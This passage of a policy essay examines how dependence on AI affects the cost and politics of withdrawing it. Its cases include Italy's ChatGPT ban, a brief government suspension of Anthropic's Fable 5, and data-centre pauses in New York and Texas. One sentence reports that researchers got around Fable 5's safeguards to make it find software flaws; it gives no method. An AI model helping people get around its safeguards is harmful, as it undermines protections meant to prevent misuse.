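In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using data on more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, and use of the anonymity network Tor also rose. They suggested that programmers had lost time looking for ways around the ban.

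The 50 per cent fall applies only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and only to programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On a normal day about 24 in every 1,000 of these programmers published a release, and the ban reduced that to about 12. Their activity did not change significantly on broader measures, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

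A year later Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after. This time they found no significant effect on overall output. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported problems. But less experienced ones were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

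One possible reason is that ChatGPT in 2023 made many mistakes that beginners could not spot. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. It may also have been a distraction. "Experienced" is a rough label here, meaning only that someone opened a GitHub account before 2017.

*Beyond Code* (2025), by Bonabi and colleagues, gives another estimate, an immediate fall of 8.7 per cent in Italian programmers' productivity after ChatGPT was banned. It also explains that such estimates may be too low because the researchers could not tell programmers who had lost ChatGPT from those who still used it through a VPN. If 30 per cent of users had got around the ban without any loss, an overall fall of 8.7 per cent would mean a fall of about 12.4 per cent among the rest.

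Researchers studying the same four weeks found a halving of output, a modest fall or no overall effect, depending on whom they counted and what they counted as output. There was nothing like a lasting collapse in any of the results.

Financial analysts seem to have lost more. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied 177 analysts who covered 112 Italian companies, and identified those in Italy by the country codes of their office telephones. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who followed the same company, so news about the company could not explain any difference. During the ban, those in Italy became 10.9 per cent less likely to issue any forecast in a given month. The gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares also widened, a sign that traders were less sure what the shares were worth.

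The later version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), makes a stronger case that the ban was the cause. Bertomeu and colleagues used AI-detection software on analysts' reports and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. The drop was larger among those whose earlier reports looked more AI-written. Their forecasts also became less accurate.

The 2023 version drew more attention to share prices. Italian companies whose work was most exposed to AI underperformed by around 9 per cent during the ban, although the Italian market as a whole did not move significantly. That fall is far too large to measure what ChatGPT was worth to those companies during the ban. If investors value a company at fifteen times its annual profit, one month's profit is 1/180 of its price, so even a company that earned nothing in April should have lost only about 0.6 per cent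 of its value if investors expected normal business in May. The exposed shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban had shaken investors' confidence in the longer term, perhaps because investors feared stricter regulation. If so, the fall reflects expectations about future rules and is weak evidence of dependence in April 2023.

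A short ban with easy workarounds can show who is disrupted immediately and how fast they adapt, but not how much people would lose under a permanent ban. People who expect a service to return may postpone work instead of finding another way to do it, which exaggerates the loss if they catch up afterwards. They may also cope in ways they could keep up for a month but not a year, such as working late.

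The Italian ban was also narrow. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. ChatGPT was only four months old, so hardly any company could have reorganised around it. The Italian studies therefore measure dependence near its beginning, on a much weaker model than today's.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access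 to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had set up a script that greeted the model about once a minute. He recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, less than five hours after the directive arrived (Willison, 2026). The error message directed users to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

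On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of American users. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

In its statement, Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That many people may have had access to it, but only for three days. Claude's coding tool can record the model's name in the description of a pull request (a proposed change to a program). *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used these records to compare 297 developers who had named Fable 5 in those three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5.

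| | Fable 5 available, 9–12 June | Suspended | Available again, 2–15 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 297 developers' pull requests naming Fable 5 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6 per cent of the pull requests named Opus 4.8, so most of the work moved to the substitute recommended in the error message. Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, against 80.0 for Fable 5. Yet the developers' success rate barely changed. The share of pull requests merged into a project within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 available than during the suspension, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The developers did not slow down either, opening 4.8 pull requests per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

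This is the best measurement so far of what users lose when a leading model disappears, but it would miss several kinds of loss. More than 90 per cent of the developers' pull requests had succeeded even before Fable 5 came out, so a better model could raise the rate only slightly. In a sample that Hua checked, the developer who wrote the change had also approved it in 95 per cent of cases, so a success means only that the developer was satisfied. A developer who worked longer to get the same result from Opus 4.8 would appear unaffected. Hua suspects that the older model could already do most of the tasks people give to AI, in which case the loss would have been larger for the few people with harder tasks.

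Evidence from office work supports the same conclusion. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that Fable 5 scored about the same as Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model, on a set of business cases. A manager who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have switched to Sonnet 4.6 for similar work with almost no loss in performance.

Users of Mythos 5 may have lost more. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other, so they had no equal substitute. Hua's study does not cover these users. The harm from a security flaw that someone would have found in June may not show up until an attacker uses it.

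Many developers did not go back to Fable 5, and price was probably one reason. Subscribers could use it within their normal limits only until 7 July, after which they had to pay extra. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reports that this period was shorter than the one originally offered. Willison cites billing data from companies that use Ramp's credit cards, which show that Opus 4.8 was the largest item of Anthropic spending in July, at 28 per cent. Uncertainty may have mattered too. On 12 July Willison wrote that OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long Fable would stay available. If so, the suspension made customers less dependent on Anthropic by reminding them that they could lose access to its models.

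The suspension caused little disruption because good substitutes were available, but those substitutes also limited what it could achieve. If a substitute can do all of a model's useful work, it can often do the harmful work as well. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Regulators had a similar problem with PFAS when producers replaced restricted compounds with chemically similar ones.

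### Longer transitions, attached users and outages

In February 2026, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because, as Bove recounts, the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that the department would move to other suppliers within six months, whereas the developers had needed about a day to switch.

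The department had good reason to expect a slow change. Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where every replacement needs security approval and has to work with software that contractors built around the old model. Still, an official set the six-month limit during a public dispute, and it may have been longer or shorter than the work required. The limit suggests that changing suppliers inside a secure institution takes months, but it doesn't show how much work the institution loses in the meantime.

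For some users, a newer model is no substitute for an older one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some described losing it as losing a friend. After they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Among 700 million users, that would be 700,000 people. Hua's measure would have recorded no loss for them, because they were not trying to finish a piece of work.

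Outages are the most common kind of withdrawal, and they come without warning. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages as natural experiments and found that trading in American shares declined while the service was down, especially in companies with recent news. This fits the Italian evidence that investors use chatbots to digest information. But an outage lasts hours, so researchers can measure only the loss before people have found a substitute. That loss may not matter to investors who can wait a few hours to trade.

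### How dependence deepens

All these interruptions affected people who could still do the work another way. They may become less able to do so the longer they use AI.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured such a change in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

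The study was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, though, the hospitals became more dependent on AI even if the AI never improved. For example, if doctors using AI find adenomas in 32 per cent of patients, withdrawing it on the first day would have lowered the detection rate by 3.6 percentage points, to 28.4 per cent. Withdrawing it after the fall would lower the rate by 9.6 points, to 22.4 per cent. Doctors might regain their skill with practice, but nobody yet knows how fast.

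Losing access to AI is a harder problem for a firm that has hired fewer junior staff. If an accounting firm cuts its intake from ten trainees a year to five, then after six years it has 30 fewer people with up to six years' experience. It can't replace that experience by hiring 30 graduates when it loses its AI, and if its competitors made the same cut, it can't recruit experienced accountants from them either. Whether AI has caused much of the recent fall in entry-level hiring is disputed, but a shortage of experienced staff would make withdrawing AI more expensive whatever caused the shortage.

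AI also becomes entrenched, in Collingridge's sense, when firms redesign their work around it. If an insurer has only given its claims handlers a chatbot, they will work more slowly without it. But an insurer that has AI read every claim, has closed its regional offices and promises customers an answer in ten minutes would have to rebuild a department if AI were withdrawn.

Such redesign seems uncommon so far. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds that the benefits of AI at work appear more in individual tasks than in wider workplace systems. This is disappointing for companies that want larger gains, but it means that many of them could still withdraw AI fairly easily. Redesigning their systems around AI would make it more profitable but also harder to give up.

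### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers the company controlled or rented. To withdraw an open-weight model, a government would have to find every copy of its files, including those on private disks and in other countries.

A ban would still have some effect. Authorities can order websites to stop distributing the model files and cloud companies to stop running them. Many users would then lose convenient access to the largest models, which need expensive hardware. But the ban would mostly affect people who obey the law. A hospital would delete its copy, while a criminal group would keep one and could also keep any version it had stripped of safeguards. These copies become less important as better models appear, but they keep their abilities.

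Banning an open-weight model is more like banning PCBs than suspending Fable 5, because copies already in circulation remain. Publishing the weights is therefore not a corrigible decision, in Collingridge's terms.

For users, though, this permanence is an advantage. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't depend on a supplier's prices, outages or disputes with the government. But because nobody can take the model back, attackers can keep using it too.

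### Estimating the cost of a withdrawal

To estimate what a restriction would cost, a government should first state exactly what would become unavailable, to whom, and with how much notice. For each sector, it can then list the main tasks people do with AI and find out what they would do instead. The daily loss is the value of the work done with AI minus the value of the work done with the best substitute. The total cost is the sum of these losses over the interruption, plus the expense of switching, minus the value of any work people catch up on later.

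The daily loss changes over time, so the length of the interruption matters as much as the sector. In an invented example, a software company and a call centre each produce 100 units of value per working day and lose all AI without notice. The software company loses 30 units a day in the first week while its programmers reorganise, and 15 a day after that. The call centre has replaced most of its staff with AI, so it loses 80 units a day for the first 20 working days, until it has hired and trained new people. It then loses 5 a day. After a one-day interruption, both catch up on half of the lost work.

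| Length of interruption | Loss to software company | Loss to call centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working day | 15 | 40 |
| 20 working days | 375 | 1,600 |
| 240 working days | 3,675 | 2,700 |

The call centre loses more in an outage or a month-long suspension, but the software company loses more from a permanent ban. Multiplying the call centre's first-month loss by twelve would give 19,200 units for the year, about seven times the correct figure. Advance notice also changes the result. If the call centre had a month to hire and train people before the AI was withdrawn, it would avoid most of its loss but pay some extra wages.

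Output with the best substitute for AI is the hardest quantity to measure. Asking users is easy, but they may not have tried the alternatives, and companies that oppose a restriction have reason to exaggerate, as the refiners did over lead. A better method is to withdraw AI from randomly chosen teams for several weeks and compare them with teams that keep it. This would still understate the loss in a real withdrawal, because the teams without AI could get help from colleagues who still had it.

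Substitutes can also run out. A few hundred developers can move to Opus 4.8 without anyone noticing, but if a supplier with hundreds of millions of users shut down, its competitors might not have enough chips to serve them all. A hospital that uses no AI might also stop treating patients if AI were withdrawn, because the company that schedules its staff can't work without it. Adding up sectors one by one misses this indirect dependence.

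Other mistakes make the cost look too high. If a hospital's lost output already includes the operations it cancelled because of the scheduling company, adding the company's lost fees counts part of that loss twice. An estimate should also subtract any harm that stops when the AI is withdrawn. Italy's less experienced programmers seem to have done slightly better work in the week they lost ChatGPT, but a forecast that counted every use of AI as a benefit would have counted them as worse off.

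## Judging whether governments still act as dependence grows

A good estimate of what a restriction would cost matters only if somebody is still willing to impose one. Officials have reasons not to restrict a technology once growth, savings and jobs depend on it. Suppose a rule would cost a country 10 units next year and has a 50 per cent chance of preventing harm worth 40 units ten years from now. Its expected benefit is 20 units, so the country should adopt it. But a governor who faces voters in two years will have to answer for the cost, and will probably have left office before anyone can tell whether the rule prevented the harm.

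Dependence can also make inaction the right choice. If the rule's cost rises to 25 because more firms now rely on the technology, the country as a whole would lose by adopting it. So when a government does less as a technology spreads, outsiders can't tell whether it is weighing the costs correctly or counting only those that arrive before the next election. Governments can still act after people have come to depend on a technology. They first controlled leaded petrol, CFCs, PCBs and PFAS at least two decades after that point.

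### The recession argument

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, has made the economic argument openly. In November 2025 he warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Some readers took this as a hint that the government would rescue AI companies. According to Asianet Newsable, Sacks replied the next day that he had already opposed bailouts and did not think the industry needed one.

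In May 2026 Sacks went further, writing in a post that stopping AI's progress now would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). He had left the adviser's post by then but still sat on the President's council of science advisers, according to Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP* (2026). He put AI's share of first-quarter growth at 75 per cent, but that figure ignores imports. Federal Reserve economists subtracted imports and put the share at about a third.

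Sacks was describing two different events. The first is a collapse in investment, which could happen without any new law if investors lose faith in AI, and in that case he would let the companies fail. The second is a deliberate halt to all progress in AI, but few of the laws under discussion would do anything like that. A duty to report accidents within three days, for example, would not limit what a developer can build. Even if Sacks is right about a general halt, his argument is weak against narrower rules.

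Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, estimates that a $10 trillion loss from falling AI share prices would reduce spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 per cent of GDP, because people typically cut their spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of stock market wealth they lose. He calls this a heavy drag on growth but thinks it would probably not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. The 2008 crisis did more damage partly because half of the lost wealth was in housing, and people cut their spending two or three times as much for each dollar of housing wealth they lose.

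That estimate leaves out the data centres that companies would stop building. If AI investment merely stopped growing, economic growth would lose the third that AI supplied in early 2026 and fall from 2.1 per cent to about 1.4. The cut in household spending would lower it to about 0.7, and a steep fall in investment could take it below zero. So Sacks's warning of a recession is plausible for a crash, but not for most regulation.

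A smaller test came after the midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion within days. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links the fall to the prospect of a different AI policy. By Bivens's rule, a loss of that size would cut spending by about $50 billion, or 0.16 per cent of GDP. If fear of new rules drove the sell-off, investors evidently believe governments can still restrain the industry.

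Supporters of regulation tend to treat AI's economic importance as a reason to act. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". They say AI may transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, and they ask governments and industry to start building guardrails. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) objects that the statement assigns no specific obligation to anyone, although executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among those who signed it. A statement without specific obligations is easy to sign, so it is weak evidence that its signatories would accept any particular rule.

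### The American order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to curb state laws on AI. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones and withhold some broadband funding from the states that passed them. It also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' purchases of AI.

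*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, gives several reasons for a national framework. It says that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups. Citing Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, it contends that some state laws may force models to give false answers. It also says that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. The order mentions trillions of dollars of investment as an achievement of the administration's policy, but it does not argue that losing this investment would harm the country.

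The economic argument is more prominent in what Trump said about the order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying that overregulation by the states threatens a "Major Growth 'Engine'". In the same short statement, he complains of "Woke AI" and predicts that China will easily catch up. LatestLY's *Right now we're winning by a lot* reports that Trump said at the signing that there would be only one winner, probably the United States or China. According to Bove's *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (2026), Sacks made the same argument at Davos in January, worrying that 1,200 state laws could lose America the race.

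Rivalry and dependence are easy to confuse because both give governments a reason not to restrain AI. When a country depends on AI, restraint would take away something it already has. Rivalry is the fear of losing ground to another country, which a government could feel even if AI contributed nothing to its country's growth. A few days before the order, Trump said state laws could destroy AI "in its infancy", according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025). That is close to the opposite of a dependence argument, since nobody depends much on an industry that new.

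Lobbying also played some part, because the technology industry had been asking for such an order, according to TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections* (2025). It is hard to say how much lobbying mattered, since the administration already agreed with the industry. According to the order, Trump had revoked President Biden's AI policy in January 2025, before any of the growth figures Sacks later cited existed. Dependence therefore can't have caused the policy, although it may have given officials a better argument for it.

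Congress faced the same economy but did not ban state AI laws. An earlier proposal failed amid criticism from both parties, according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025), and in December legislators also left a ban out of the annual defence bill. The president's order is weaker than a statute. In EPIC's *The Record* (2025), the director of litigation at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that supports regulation, points out that the order names no legal authority that would let the president override state laws. The group has since contested every federal attempt to override them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

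Since then, members of Congress have offered new federal controls in exchange for overriding state laws. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would also require audits of four leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

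In September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger plan, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It too would override state laws. The negotiators had published no text, so the plan is evidence only that some senators were willing to discuss a real limit.

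### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but weeks before that date the EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products such as medical devices, it moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028.

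The official reasons are mostly about readiness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A company can't easily prove, for example, that its hiring software meets an unfinished standard. In June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully named the authorities that would oversee the Act, according to Forkast. *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that businesses had been worried about the August date because they lacked standards and guidelines.

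Officials also talked about growth. EEAS's press release *Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Cypriot minister calling the change a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The same drive to simplify rules has produced ten packages of amendments, on subjects that include farming, chemicals, defence and sustainability. Because European governments are relaxing rules on farming as well as AI, a general worry about competitiveness explains more than dependence on AI does. That worry is about growth that Europe hopes to gain, whereas dependence concerns growth it would lose.

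Industry pressure is harder to separate from doubts about the rule, because companies stood to benefit from delay and also had a good argument for it. The regulation mentions consultations with "stakeholders" but does not record who asked for what.

The same EU law also tightened some rules. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and the bans took effect on 2 December 2026. It also cut the extra time some developers had to start marking AI-generated content, from six months to three. But it weakened a duty already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they need only take measures to support that understanding. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

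### Disclosure laws and national security

American states kept legislating after Trump's order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. These details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, seven months after the order. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028.

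These laws address a weakness that let PFAS makers keep their test results to themselves for decades. But they place few requirements on AI developers' products. The duties are mainly to publish, report and submit to inspection, so a developer could comply fully and still sell a model that employers use to reject job applicants unfairly. A first violation in New York carries a fine of up to $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

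The federal government has taken stronger action on national security grounds. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Within weeks, though, officials had used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

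An administration that warns against slowing AI was willing to stop a leading model three days after its launch. This is evidence against the idea that dependence has made governments powerless, but it is weaker than it seems because users had good substitutes for that model. The same officials might hesitate to withdraw every model of that quality at once.

Görgen points out that no legislature voted for this system. The administration has also refused to release information about the testing framework, The Information reported in November. This arrangement lets officials act quickly, but outsiders can't tell which dangers officials look for or how often they ask for changes. The government now uses advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to protect critical infrastructure, Görgen adds, so it is coming to depend on the products it is supposed to check.

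The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry under its consumer protection power over unfair and deceptive practices. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that it sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Trump's order of December 2025 had asked the commission to use the ban on deceptive practices against state laws. The inquiry may end without any penalty, so it isn't yet an example of control.

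Britain's plan is at an even earlier stage. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the government's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain would seek agreement on it while chairing the G20 in 2027. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Waiting for other countries protects British firms from rules that their foreign rivals don't face, but it delays any duty that a British court could enforce.

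### Pauses on data centres

The clearest limits governments set in 2026 are on data centres. On 14 July New York became the first state to halt new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. The halt lasts up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Projects seeking more than 12 gigawatts of power, including some that are not data centres, were waiting for connections in the state (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

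Texas is a better test of dependence because it accounts for about a quarter of America's planned AI infrastructure, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026). In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called the state "the epicenter of AI development". Ten months later, during an election campaign, he ordered the state's environmental agency to withhold permits from data centres until officials had finished auditing their use of power and water.

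The pause was incomplete and did not last. Some permits passed through the agency's automated filing system, and the agency had to suspend 17 of them. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, less than two weeks after Abbott lost the election and before the grid operator had published its findings. One of the first went to a gas-fired power plant for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had predicted for months that he would lift the pause after the vote.

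Hinojosa has promised an immediate moratorium on new data centre permits until the legislature passes protections. She wants to make developers prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water, end developers' subsidies, and give communities a say over where data centres go. She takes office on 19 January 2027, and laws passed that spring would generally take effect on 1 September. If Texas builds a quarter of the 23 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the country to add each year, a seven-month pause on every project would postpone about 3.4 gigawatts, or nearly $140 billion of spending. The real figure would be lower, because developers could continue under permits they already have or build elsewhere. The industry's trade association insists that construction will continue, and Trump has promised to cooperate with states that welcome data centres, according to The Dispute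 Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

Voters elsewhere were just as willing to restrict data centres. On 3 November there were 41 local votes on them across ten states, and 40 went against development. Sacks's assumption that voters who dislike AI would still reward growth looks wrong for data centres, probably because of how the harms and benefits are distributed. A town gets the noise, the demand for water and perhaps higher power bills early on, while most of the jobs end with construction and most of the gains go to shareholders and users elsewhere. Elections discourage officials from acting on slow harms, but they encourage action here because the harms come early.

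The pauses show that heavy planned investment doesn't prevent control, even in Texas. But they apply to unfinished projects, which are much cheaper to stop than working data centres. They also affect what AI does only indirectly, because if a campus moves from Texas to Ohio, its chips can run the same models for the same employers.

### Fewer controls or different ones

| Measure | Kind of control | Position in early December 2026 |
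|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit | Audits start in 2028 |
| US testing before release | National security | Voluntary on paper |
| FTC inquiry | Consumer protection | No outcome yet |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Conditions on use | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
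| EU bans on sexual deepfakes | Limit on use | In force |
| New York data-centre pause | Limit on building | In force for up to a year |
| Texas data-centre pause | Limit on building | Lifted; the next governor promises another |
| Manchester Compact | International principles | Proposed |

Governments are still controlling AI, probably more than in 2024. Nobody has counted every measure, though, and a count would give a reporting form the same weight as a ban. In the United States, the new measures mostly concern disclosure and national security. In Europe, the duties that governments postponed cover economically valuable uses, such as screening job applicants and borrowers, while the uses they banned have hardly any economic value.

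Dependence would produce this pattern, but so could differences between the harms. Employers who rely on screening software will fight to keep it, while no country's growth depends on fake nude pictures. However, the harm from those pictures is also undisputed and has identifiable victims, whereas fairness in hiring is difficult to define and test, which is one reason the standards were late. It is fair to say that control has shifted away from limits on ordinary commercial use, but much less certain that dependence caused the shift.

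### What would show that dependence was the cause

Officials' statements can't show whether dependence on AI is what keeps governments from restricting it, because the same officials also mention economic growth, competition with China and badly designed rules. Researchers would need a record of proposals as well as laws. For each proposed restriction, the record should state where and when it was proposed, what it would have limited, how far legislators weakened it and whether it passed. It should also include how much each place depended on AI before the proposal, measured by jobs, tax revenue, savings and what local users would lose. Finally, it should cover spending on lobbying and how prepared agencies were to enforce the rule.

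Researchers could then compare places over time. In an invented example, legislators consider 100 proposals a year in states that depend heavily on AI and another 100 in states that don't. In 2023 both groups pass 20. In 2026 the dependent states pass 10 and the others pass 16. Rivalry with China and threats from Washington affect every state, so they could explain a fall of 4 in both groups. Dependence might explain the additional fall of 6 in the dependent states.

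If states that depend more on data centres regulate them less, dependence may not be the only reason. Lobbying could also contribute, since companies lobby hardest where they have invested most, so researchers would have to compare states with similar investment but different amounts of lobbying. Lenient policy can also create dependence. Texas gave large data centres a twenty-year tax exemption in 2015, and a state that welcomes an industry will end up with more of it. A better comparison would use changes in dependence that had nothing to do with politics, such as a company abandoning a campus because of its own financial problems. If legislators there then became stricter than those in similar places, dependence had probably been holding them back.

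The record would still miss bills that nobody introduced. A legislator who expects the district's largest employer to block a proposal may never write it down, so the most dependent places could show a high success rate for a few modest bills. Early drafts, consultation responses and interviews with legislative staff would reveal some of the unintroduced proposals.

A simpler test will come in December 2027, when Europe's duties for high-risk AI are due to start. If governments postpone them again even though the technical standards are ready, unfinished standards will no longer explain the delay. If the duties start on time and European employers are using far more AI than in 2026, the case that dependence causes governments to delay will be much weaker.

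## Deciding whether to act now or wait

A government willing to restrict AI still has to decide when. If it acts now, it may give up benefits to prevent a harm that would never have occurred. If it waits, it will know more, but AI may be harder to control by then. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, starting with decisions about dams and wilderness.

### The value of keeping a choice open

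In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. A government can build a dam later if it waits, but it can't recover a valley it has already flooded. Preserving the valley therefore has extra value that an ordinary forecast leaves out, because only a government that has waited can make full use of what it learns. They concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity to some extent if it does irreversible damage. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

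Economists call this extra worth option value or, more exactly, quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information that a government gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Even a government that doesn't mind risk and cares only about average results should give up something for it. But waiting has this value only if the government can learn something in the meantime, so if nobody will know more about the valley in ten years, waiting only postpones the electricity.

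### How costly withdrawal has to be

Suppose a country can either allow wide use of a new AI system immediately, which yields 10 units of benefit in the first period, or limit its use, which yields 4. Limiting use gives up 6 units, including any gains consumers would have made. In the second period, wide use yields 30 units, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the system will also cause 100 units of harm. Everyone knows by the end of the first period whether the system will cause this harm. Withdrawing it costs nothing after limited use and K units after wide use.

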